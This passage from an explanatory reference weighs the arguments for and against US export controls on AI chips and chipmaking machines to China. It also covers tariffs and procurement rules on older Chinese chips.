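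The argument weakens if a laboratory can get good models without many chips. One way is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's. It attributed the small gap to Chinese talent, distillation, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. If that is right, chip controls cannot produce a long lead by themselves, and Anthropic also asks for action against distillation. But the gap could also be small because computing power matters less than this camp believes.

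### Military and intelligence uses

In June 2026 Amodei described a future AI system as a country of 100 million geniuses. Its government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. This is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

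Anthropic reports that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It also cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. With its help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that AI could replace many of the people a government needs for surveillance and repression, and cites the facial recognition and biometric databases that Chinese security agencies use in Xinjiang.

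Withholding chips helps only where having the best model matters, and cyber operations are the clearest case. A defender who has the stronger model a few months early can repair flaws before an attacker finds them. Drone swarms are a weaker case, because the PLA is already using models that DeepSeek built while the controls were in force. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. The speed of adoption matters too, and Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. It expects governments to field new capabilities in "weeks, not years", which is plausible for hacking software but much faster than armed forces usually buy equipment.

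### How many chips China can make

Chinese output of AI chips would be only 1–2% of American output in 2026, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), because China lacks the capacity to make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Huawei did not plan to match Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster, though Huawei's is growing too. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's output of processors for Huawei would rise about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026.

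IFP concludes from this shortage that American sales add to China's total computing power and displace few Chinese chips. Chinese companies want more accelerators than Huawei can supply, and Beijing has protected Huawei's market anyway by banning imports of two weakened Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D.

IFP also estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The range depends on how fully American companies use a fast 4-bit mode that Blackwell chips have and Huawei's lack. With unlimited H200 exports, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, and Chinese laboratories could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more. Actual policy falls between these cases because BIS caps shipments at half of American volume. IFP's figures exclude chips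 each country already had. For total computing power, Anthropic cites an American advantage of about 11 times if Washington tightens the rules, which is close to the ratio in the calculation above.

These ratios would hold only if smuggling stayed small. Amodei argued in 2025 that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but that it is "hard to hide $100B or even $10B". American prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At about $20,000 a chip, the price implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek's stock, that sum would buy at most 125,000 chips. That is more than twice the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly owned at the time, but far fewer than the millions that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI will require. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that the effect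 of the controls would "hinge" on the government's ability to close such loopholes.

Supporters think that denying China advanced chips costs little in lost sales while chips are scarce. IFP points out that H200s and Blackwells compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity, so when supply is tight, each H200 made for China leaves less of that capacity for American and allied buyers.

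### Why machines as well as chips

If the United States withheld only finished accelerators, Chinese factories could buy the machines to make their own and sell them in China without facing their strongest competitor. Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to prevent this. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) grouped chips with "the tools needed to manufacture them" as the most important factor the United States can control. He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly.

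Losing a lithography machine to China is also more serious than losing a chip, because the machine helps make new chips every year it runs, while an accelerator adds only its own computing power. The machine's supplier also keeps some influence after the sale through servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict. Anthropic argues that Chinese chipmakers will stay far behind without EUV machines, especially if Washington also closes the gaps in the rules on DUV machines and their maintenance.

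This part of the strategy depends on other countries, especially the Netherlands and Japan. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. The Dutch government has called the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders unacceptable between partners, and ASML has warned Dutch members of parliament that the measures could provoke Chinese retaliation, as Stan reports. If Washington has to threaten countries into joining, the coalition may be less reliable than the one Amodei describes.

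### Why rising demand would strengthen the controls

In early 2025, DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei guessed that the largest American laboratories had only two or three times as many. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions. Since 50,000 is only 5% of one million, the supply that kept DeepSeek near the front in 2025 would be of little use at that scale. As the requirement rises, smugglers have to move far more chips to make the same difference.

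Companies also need chips to serve their customers, and accelerators used for this are unavailable for research. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue to pay for more research. AI that helps develop its successors would speed up the cycle, because a company could turn spare computing power directly into research. This argument assumes that the best models keep needing more chips. If progress levelled off, or if armed forces could do what they wanted with older models, China could catch up with the chips it has.

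### Three different aims

People who accept the argument still disagree about what the controls are for. The narrowest aim is to keep advanced chips from China's military and intelligence services. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only "to prevent them from gaining military dominance". A ban on military buyers alone would be hard to enforce, because the PLA buys commercial models and a cloud company can run military work on civilian chips. So Amodei supports a broad restriction even though his aim is narrow. As a compromise, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that the United States sell chips about as good as those China makes in commercial quantities but limit the number, because large stocks of weaker chips also have military uses.

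A broader aim is to slow all Chinese AI, including civilian AI. Sullivan's 2022 standard fits this aim, and so does IFP's call for the largest possible advantage, which IFP justifies partly by the market share of American cloud companies. Officials would not need to separate military from civilian users, but they would have no obvious point at which to stop. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in Foreign Affairs that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum belief behind this approach, that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins.

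Others want the lead because it provides time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated his proposal that the United States seek cooperation with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Many safety rules would use up little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1–2%.

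A deliberate slowdown would use up more of the lead. If American companies were 20 months ahead and paused for a year while China continued, their lead would shrink to eight months. If they spent the lead racing each other, they would gain no time for safety. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. But a Chinese government that expects to stay behind whatever it signs has little reason to accept limits, and Amodei does not offer to relax the controls in return.

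Whether H200 sales are acceptable depends on what the controls are meant to achieve. Someone concerned only with military use could accept sales to civilian companies if the screening of buyers and remote users worked. Someone who wants the largest possible lead would oppose every sale that adds to China's computing power. Someone who wants time for safety work could accept sales if the remaining lead were still long enough for that work, which depends on how many chips Nvidia ships.

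## The case for selling advanced chips to China

Nvidia has shipped few H200s to China. These shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the chips that its American licences covered. The best-known arguments for selling date from early 2025, when Washington was the main obstacle, so anyone who makes them now has to explain what happens if Beijing doesn't want the chips.

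Nvidia argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and both it and ASML argue that withholding products helps their Chinese rivals. The Dutch government argues that Washington should not decide what a Dutch company may sell, which one can accept without thinking that selling to China is wise.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Jensen Huang is Nvidia's chief executive again, 11 days after he resigned, according to Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026). In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also said America should always get the most advanced chips first, and be able to get more of them than any other country. Selling China good chips that are not the newest would fit both principles, which is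 roughly what the H200 policy allows.

Chinese developers depend on Nvidia mostly because of its software. They program its chips with CUDA, a platform that runs only on Nvidia hardware. As a laboratory builds up CUDA code, its engineers learn to make that code fast. To move to Huawei's processors, they have to rewrite and retest the parts closest to the hardware. Each new CUDA user also makes the platform more attractive to others, who then have more tools to borrow and more trained engineers to hire. If Chinese developers lose access to Nvidia chips, they will put the same effort into Huawei's software, which will make it easier for other countries to adopt. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, connects Huang's statement to Congress with keeping CUDA relevant.

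A senior staff source quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA says Huawei AI GPU demand will skyrocket* warned that a Chinese open model, which anyone could download and run, could create worldwide demand for Huawei's chips if it were tuned for them. A company in Jakarta that wanted to run the model cheaply would have a reason to buy the chips it runs best on. Nvidia similarly predicted, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*, that companies will turn to Huawei where American platforms are absent.

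Huang compares this with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier and Washington later struggled to persuade other countries to remove Huawei's equipment. The comparison supports his point that a company can grow large at home and then sell abroad. But export controls did not cause the United States to lose the 5G market, because the large American makers of mobile network equipment had merged with foreign companies or left the business years earlier.

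Officials in the Trump administration made the same argument. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that selling China older chips would deny Huawei the sales it needed to become a worldwide competitor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. When Trump announced the H200 sales that December, he also cited American jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers.

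The other half of the argument is that sales to China would add to the profits that fund Nvidia's research into its next chips. In May 2025 Huang predicted that the Chinese market would probably be worth $50 billion within two or three years, and said that access to it would create American jobs, as Fortune (2025) reported. That was about 38% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year at the time, which was $130 billion. But Nvidia has since announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year alone. At that rate its annual revenue would be about $463 billion, and $50 billion would be 11% of that even if Nvidia won the whole Chinese market. Its forecast of about $130 billion for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can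 therefore pay for its research without China for now, though China could matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

Those who favour denying China the chips have a stronger reply on Huawei's sales. The Institute for Progress argues that American chips take few sales from Huawei as long as Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand. Nvidia's supporters can answer that even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, its software platform will improve more slowly if the best Chinese engineers write for Nvidia's CUDA.

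Many in Congress reject the idea that market share should decide the question. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, told Huang at the hearing that the AI race "is not simply about market share", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that only people who stood to profit seemed willing to let China's military use American AI technology. Nvidia's interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false, and Anthropic has a commercial interest on the other side. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), Feith, a former National Security Council official, rejects the idea that the US must choose between business and security, and credits the controls with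 preserving America's economic and military advantages.

### Beijing's preference for its own chips

The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold back the country's development in the name of security. When Congress moved to add the three chip bills to the defence package in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

Beijing also steers Chinese buyers away from American chips. By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, it had begun encouraging companies to use domestic processors, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. It banned foreign AI chips from new state data-centre projects and had customs officers check semiconductor imports more closely, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. Huang says Nvidia's share of China's AI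 chip market fell from 95% to zero, though later H200 shipments mean it is no longer exactly zero.

In 2025 Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge because Washington had blocked sales of its H20 chip to China. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, it took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200, which Washington had approved for sale to China but Beijing was restricting.

The argument that chip sales keep China dependent on the US fails if China refuses to rely on American chips. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. The state-run newspaper Global Times quotes industry observers who say the move to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Beijing has an interest in saying that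 tighter controls would achieve nothing, but if the observers are right, looser controls won't restore Nvidia's position either.

Huang's supporters can argue that the controls are to blame for Beijing's attitude, and they are probably partly right. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips in huge numbers until Washington showed that it could cut them off, and the reversals over the H20 gave them another reason to find a second supplier. But Beijing was already pursuing independence in chips before 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, named semiconductors as a priority, and US sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei before 2020 made the goal more urgent. Lifting the controls now would not remove the risk that a later president would bring them back.

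Offering better chips might overcome some of China's resistance to buying American ones. Huang said in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). But Huawei's processors are improving, so Washington would have to keep raising the performance limit on exports to keep American chips attractive. Keeping China dependent therefore tends to require selling it the chips that supporters of export controls most want to withhold.

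Beijing could also allow H200s only where Huawei is weakest, such as in training large models, and keep them out of state data centres, where Huawei's chips can already do the work. China would then get the computing power it lacks while Huawei kept a guaranteed market. This would be the worst result for Nvidia's argument. The restrictions described above are consistent with such a plan but don't prove that Beijing has one.

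### How denial could help Chinese manufacturers

Huang called the controls a "failure" in May 2025 and warned that American companies would cede the Chinese market to Huawei (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). In remarks prepared for a House interview on 1 December 2026, he said that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards. This argument is about the money and experience Huawei could gain, regardless of which software Chinese developers prefer.

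Economists call this the infant-industry argument. A new manufacturer has high costs and makes poor products at first, so customers buy from an established foreign rival. A tariff that keeps the rival out gives the newcomer time to learn. Governments normally have to impose such protection themselves, which leaves their own buyers with higher prices and worse goods. An American export ban gives Chinese chipmakers similar protection without Beijing having to do anything.

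The reply for accelerators is that Beijing already protects Huawei's market, whatever Washington does. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* also quotes Huang as saying that China has "all the chips they need" and that Huawei is "flourishing in our absence". The first remark is hard to reconcile with the smuggling and the demand for rented chips abroad. It also weakens his case, since a country with all the chips it needs would not be a $50 billion opportunity.

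The argument is stronger for chipmaking machines, because Chinese fabs still want foreign ones. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to try a Chinese machine that may spoil wafers for months while engineers find its faults. But the machine's maker can't find many of those faults until a fab uses it in production. If ASML has to stop selling to Chinese fabs, they must help Chinese toolmakers improve, and the toolmakers gain revenue and experience they could not get before.

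ASML says that a blockade would speed up China's development of chipmaking equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Critics of the MATCH Act say that Chinese companies could take apart, modify and copy the machines they already have. Chinese fabs have more than 300 DUV machines, according to IO+. Copying one would still be difficult because it depends on exceptionally precise lenses and moving parts, which a manufacturer cannot learn to make just by looking at them.

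Chinese toolmakers have made some progress. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in production, according to Global Times. But these are "dry" DUV machines, which print coarser patterns than immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. Chinese fabs use immersion machines for 7 nm chips, so the company's progress is more relevant to older chips than to AI accelerators.

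John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee and a sponsor of the MATCH Act, draws the opposite conclusion from ASML's warning. He told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. On that view, ASML will lose the market whatever it does, and each machine it sells until then helps China make advanced chips. FDD Action, an advocacy group that has endorsed the bill, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain.

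Both sides could be right about the direction of each effect and still disagree because they care about different periods. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies would need 12 years to build a good immersion machine if ASML kept selling, and eight if it stopped. A ban would bring the Chinese machine forward by four years but leave Chinese fabs without new foreign machines for the eight years before it was ready. Someone who expects AI to become decisive within five years would accept that exchange, but someone who expects the rivalry to last for decades might not.

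### The Dutch objection to American rules

The Netherlands accepts some export controls but objects to the MATCH Act because it believes each country should set its own export rules. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, and it later adopted controls on some DUV machines. The United States claims authority over ASML's machines because they contain American technology, including light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. The Dutch government does not think this entitles Congress to decide what a Dutch company may sell or service in China.

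The dispute has sharpened since the summer. In June 2026, Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after talks in Washington (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By mid-November his government had formally rejected the US MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and economic risks (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament support him, and some want Europe to adopt protective measures. The government has also taken the matter to Brussels (DutchReview, *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*).

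IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual estimate of the service revenue ASML would lose, and up to $9 billion if it lost all its Chinese sales. China provides about 20% of ASML's sales this year, and Sjoerdsma has said the company might be unable to do business there at all. The $9 billion figure is best read as an upper limit because it dates from October, before the release of the December text, which exempts foreign-owned factories in China. ASML might also sell some of the machines elsewhere while demand for chips is high.

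Complying with the MATCH Act could put ASML in legal trouble in China. Under decrees adopted this year, China can impose heavy penalties on foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If the Act stopped ASML from servicing a machine under contract, the company might have to break either American or Chinese rules. IO+ also reports that critics expect Beijing to retaliate, perhaps by restricting exports of raw materials.

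Dutch critics see a double standard too. The US government wants to stop ASML from maintaining machines already sold to China, but lets Nvidia sell H200s there and takes a quarter of the proceeds. The AI Overwatch Act might narrow that difference.

Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that controls fail if one supplier stays out. If American toolmakers stop selling but ASML or Tokyo Electron continues, China still gets its machines and the Americans lose the business. Each allied government has a reason to delay, because its own companies earn the money while all the allies share the security risk. Supporters can point to the $13 billion of DUV purchases as evidence that voluntary coordination was too slow. The Act would also give allies time to write their own rules first. That addresses the practical objection better than the objection about sovereignty, because a government that must adopt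 a particular rule within 150 days has not chosen it freely.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang has helped the bill, but that criticism is irrelevant to whether the Dutch are right about ASML.

### What each side expects

The two sides make different predictions on several points:

| Question | Supporters of selling expect | Supporters of denial expect |
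| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens if Nvidia can sell freely? | Leading Chinese laboratories keep using CUDA, and Huawei loses sales | Huawei still sells all it can make, and China's total computing power rises |
| Will Huawei sell many AI chips abroad? | Yes, helped by Chinese open models | Not soon, because it cannot meet demand at home |
| What happens if ASML stops selling and servicing machines? | Chinese toolmakers improve fast enough to replace it | Chinese output of advanced chips suffers long before replacements are ready |
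| How will allies respond to American pressure? | They resist, and their companies try to remove American parts | They adopt matching controls, as the Netherlands and Japan have done before |

Both sides expect Huawei to grow, so its growth alone cannot settle the argument. Supporters of selling have to show that Huawei grew faster than it would have with Nvidia in the market, while opponents have to show that China ended up with less computing power than if Nvidia had sold freely.

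## Why US policy also targets older chips

US officials worry about China's access to AI accelerators, but with older chips they fear that cheap Chinese products will push other makers out of the market until carmakers, hospitals and arms manufacturers can get some parts only from China. So the United States leaves China mostly free to make older chips and tries to limit how many of them Americans buy.

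Older chips made up 88% of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 but only 40% of their value, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Section 301 and China* (2026). By those figures, the average newer chip sold for about 11 times as much as the average older one.

### Low prices, coercion and tampering

The economic complaint is that Chinese state money lets fabs sell below cost for years. The Congressional Research Service counts more than $150 billion in announced state funding. It also reports that some experts think China is repeating a method it used in other industries, in which subsidised companies grow in a closed home market, sell abroad at prices rivals can't match, and expand as the rivals leave.

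Buyers gain from low Chinese prices as long as other chipmakers survive, but they lose if those chipmakers close and the remaining suppliers raise prices or refuse orders. In many industries, high prices would soon bring competitors back. But building new lines for specialised chips and certifying their output takes years, so Chinese suppliers would have time to exploit their position.

One fear is that Beijing would use older chips for coercion by cutting off supplies during a dispute. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), the main official statement of the case against China's chip policy, cites Chinese export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, which applied to civilian as well as military users. These restrictions are better evidence that China is willing to cut off supplies of older chips than that it could do so effectively, because it dominates the supply of gallium far more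 completely than the supply of older chips. China's 2025 block on exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker with a Chinese owner, is a closer parallel. The low prices of older chips make the threat more credible, because Beijing would lose little revenue by withholding a part whose absence can stop a car factory. But a cut-off would give every buyer a lasting reason to find another supplier.

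Officials also worry about tampering. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, describes many opportunities to add a hidden circuit or malicious software while a chip is in production (*Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*, 2026). A hidden circuit might leak data or shut down a device when it receives a signal. Ordinary testing would probably miss it, because engineers test whether a chip does what it should and can't check everything else it might do. The council adds that tampering is far harder to detect once the chip is inside a product.

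This argument rests on the opportunity to tamper with chips, and the risk varies a lot between them. A diode that steadies a power supply has no memory or network connection, so an attacker could do little beyond making it fail early. An attacker could do much more with a microcontroller or a radio chip. The case for excluding Chinese parts is therefore stronger for some older chips than for others, and much stronger in a missile or a power station than in a toaster.

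### The Section 301 finding

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate another country's trade practices and impose tariffs without a vote in Congress. Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, opened the investigation into Chinese chips on 23 December 2024 (USTR, 2024). The Trump administration continued it and held a public hearing in March 2025. China declined to hold consultations.

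USTR issued its finding exactly a year after it began its investigation. It counted more than 100 central and local plans for the chip industry over 25 years, with over 300 qualitative and 170 quantitative targets. China's last published market-share target was 56% of sales in the international market and 80% at home. USTR says Chinese companies have little freedom to ignore such plans and can gain share only by displacing foreign companies.

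That last step is true of market share but not necessarily of sales. Suppose world sales double from $100 billion to $200 billion while the Chinese share rises from 30% to 56%. Everyone else's sales would still grow, from $70 billion to $88 billion. USTR would count this as harm too, because it objects to Chinese companies taking new markets as well as existing ones. China may also miss its targets. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, notes in its comments to USTR that Made in China 2025 set a goal of 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025 (SIA (2025)). By most estimates, China fell well short.

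USTR concluded that China's conduct was "unreasonable" and burdened American commerce. Under Section 301, a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any trade agreement, as long as it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable" (statute quoted in EY, 2025). USTR both investigates and judges Section 301 cases, so its finding carries less weight than an independent court's ruling would.

The penalty was a new tariff of 0%, which is due to rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. It is added to an existing 50% tariff from an earlier Section 301 case about forced technology transfer. That tariff began at 25% in August 2018, and Biden doubled it from 1 January 2025, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, a law firm's client note. In October 2026 USTR decided to keep the 2018 tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods after American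 businesses asked it to (Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*). An importer of $100 of Chinese chips therefore pays $50 under Section 301 today, and would pay $75 if USTR set the new tariff at 25%.

The zero rate preserved the trade truce that Trump and Xi had agreed a few weeks earlier. Sheppard Mullin calls the future increase a bargaining chip, and Transport Topics' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* also describes it as leverage in case the deal fails. The date is not firm either, because USTR can modify an action after taking it, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* (2025) points out. A company deciding whether to build a fab for older chips in Texas can't rely much on a tariff whose rate and date could both change in the next round of talks. The Congressional Research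 Service suggests that Congress could press for an immediate tariff, or ask the US International Trade Commission to study what the delay costs American industry.

Although the investigation began with older chips, the tariff covers all Chinese chips. Its 18 customs categories sort products by function into types such as processors, memories, amplifiers and diodes, and include some raw silicon and wafers. None is defined by process generation, so a 7 nm processor from SMIC would be taxed at the same rate as a 180 nm power controller.

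### The federal purchasing ban

Congress dealt with tampering separately, in Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC, the Chinese memory makers ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), or any of their subsidiaries or affiliates. The government can add other companies if it finds that they have ties to the government of a country of concern. Unless added, other Chinese producers of older chips, such as the foundry Hua Hong, are not covered by the ban.

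The FAR Council proposed detailed rules in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, but it appears not to have issued a final version by early December. For critical systems, the proposed ban would also cover some products that contain no banned chips. For example, an agency could not buy a ground control station for such a system if the station controls a drone that contains a banned chip.

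The rules cover very small purchases and ordinary commercial products, so they affect nearly every federal contract that involves electronics. But they don't forbid contractors from using Chinese chips in their own operations, as the National Law Review points out. A company with YMTC memory in its office computers could still sell products without it to the government.

Suppliers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where their chips come from and certify the result. If they later found a banned chip, they would have 72 hours to report it, although the statute allows up to 60 days. Some suppliers would have to redesign products, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. To encourage honest reporting, the law protects a supplier from civil liability if it promptly discloses a banned chip in another company's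 product.

Agencies may keep their existing equipment and continue buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, until 23 December 2028. These exceptions make the ban workable, but they mean Chinese chips will stay in federal systems for as long as the old equipment lasts.

The US government buys only a small share of the world's electronics, but the ban could affect other sales because a manufacturer that has removed a chip from the federal version of its product may not want to run a second production line for other customers. A manufacturer with few federal customers might instead stop bidding for government work.

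### Subsidy conditions and the machines China can still buy

For 10 years after receiving a CHIPS Act subsidy, a company may not expand production in China of chips more advanced than 28 nm. It can keep its existing lines for older chips there, and can add capacity for them if the new output mainly serves the Chinese market, which the Commerce Department defines as at least 85% of that output. Congress was evidently more concerned about subsidized companies adding to China's exports than about their supplying Chinese factories. The Commerce Department can recover the whole award from a company that breaks the agreement.

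China and the United States define advanced chip technology differently. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese policies treat 28 nm processes as advanced, along with silicon carbide, a material for chips that handle high voltages. Beijing encourages foreign investment and technology transfer in both, so a foreign company may find China eager to acquire a process that American law classes as old.

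Washington has chosen not to block most machines used to make older chips. A Chinese fab making logic chips above the 16/14 nm limit can usually buy American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. American toolmakers are therefore equipping the expansion that USTR wants to counter with tariffs. The Congressional Research Service lists export controls among the tools Congress could use against China's older chips, and suggests that Congress examine how American and allied companies have helped build Chinese capacity.

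People who want wider controls can argue that experience with older processes helps fabs develop newer ones. Several experts cited in the same briefing put the technology overlap between one node and the next at up to 80%. If the overlap were 80% at every step from 28 nm through 20, 14 and 10 nm to 7 nm, the 7 nm process would still share about 41% of its technology with the 28 nm one (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). This calculation is rough, and the shared part doesn't include the hardest new steps. Still, profits and trained engineers from a 28 nm line can support work on more advanced chips, so the two policies are hard to separate completely.

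Wider controls would reduce revenue for American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, and could make older chips scarce while AI data centres are adding to demand. Chinese toolmakers also come closest to matching their foreign rivals in machines for older processes, and a ban on exporting those machines to China would give them new customers.

### Chinese fabs and China's own demand

Some of the new Chinese capacity serves Chinese customers who used to import chips. China is the world's largest maker of electronics, and its planners want its electronics factories to use domestic chips. SIA complains that official measures are meant to force Chinese chips into products. If a Chinese fab replaces a German supplier of chips for Chinese washing machines, an American carmaker doesn't become more dependent on China. Counting every new Chinese fab as a threat to American supply would therefore exaggerate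 the danger.

Defenders of the tariffs reply that import substitution in China still weakens the foreign makers on whom American buyers rely. For example, the hypothetical fab from the start of this reference made a profit of $140 million a year when it sold 475,000 wafers at $3,400 each. If a quarter of those wafers went to Chinese customers who switched to domestic suppliers, the fab would sell 356,250 and, after materials and $1 billion of fixed costs, lose $145 million. An American customer might then lose a supplier even though no Chinese chip had entered the United States. But an American tariff can't bring back orders that the fab lost in China, so this argument supports subsidies or joint pressure from allies better than it supports a tariff.

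After October 2022, export controls gave Chinese local governments and state funds that wanted to invest in chips an obvious reason to choose older processes, for which they could still get equipment. If this effect was large, the controls helped create the overcapacity that the US now wants to counter with tariffs.

Beijing chose to expand production of older chips before the broad US controls of October 2022, which suggests that the controls were not the main cause. By August 2022, SMIC had already announced four large projects for chips at 28 nm and above. China's share of the market for 28–65 nm chips rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023, according to IC Insights figures cited by the Congressional Research Service, and companies must have planned many of the production lines behind that growth before October 2022. Earlier US measures against Huawei and SMIC could have influenced some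 of these plans, and the October 2022 controls may also have contributed to the expansion, especially to projects since 2023.

Buyers who depend on Chinese older chips face the same risk whatever led China to make more of them, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If controls on advanced production do push investment towards older chips, tightening those controls through the MATCH Act would make the problem worse.

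### Chips inside finished goods

The Section 301 tariff applies to bare chips, not to the many Chinese chips that reach Americans inside phones, routers and appliances. This can discourage manufacturing in the United States. If a router contains $4 of Chinese chips, a company that assembles it in Ohio pays $2 in chip tariffs at the current 50% rate. A competitor that assembles the same router in Vietnam and ships it to the United States pays no chip tariff, although it may owe other duties.

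A component tariff would close this gap by charging importers for the Chinese chips inside a product, wherever it was assembled. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option for Congress and notes that other US tariffs have exempted electronics. The government extended its steel and aluminium tariffs to products containing those metals, and Sheppard Mullin expected that the Commerce Department might do something similar for chips under Section 232. The Section 232 chip tariff of January 2026 did not include finished products, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that he planned a much broader one, with exemptions for companies that commit to making chips in America (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

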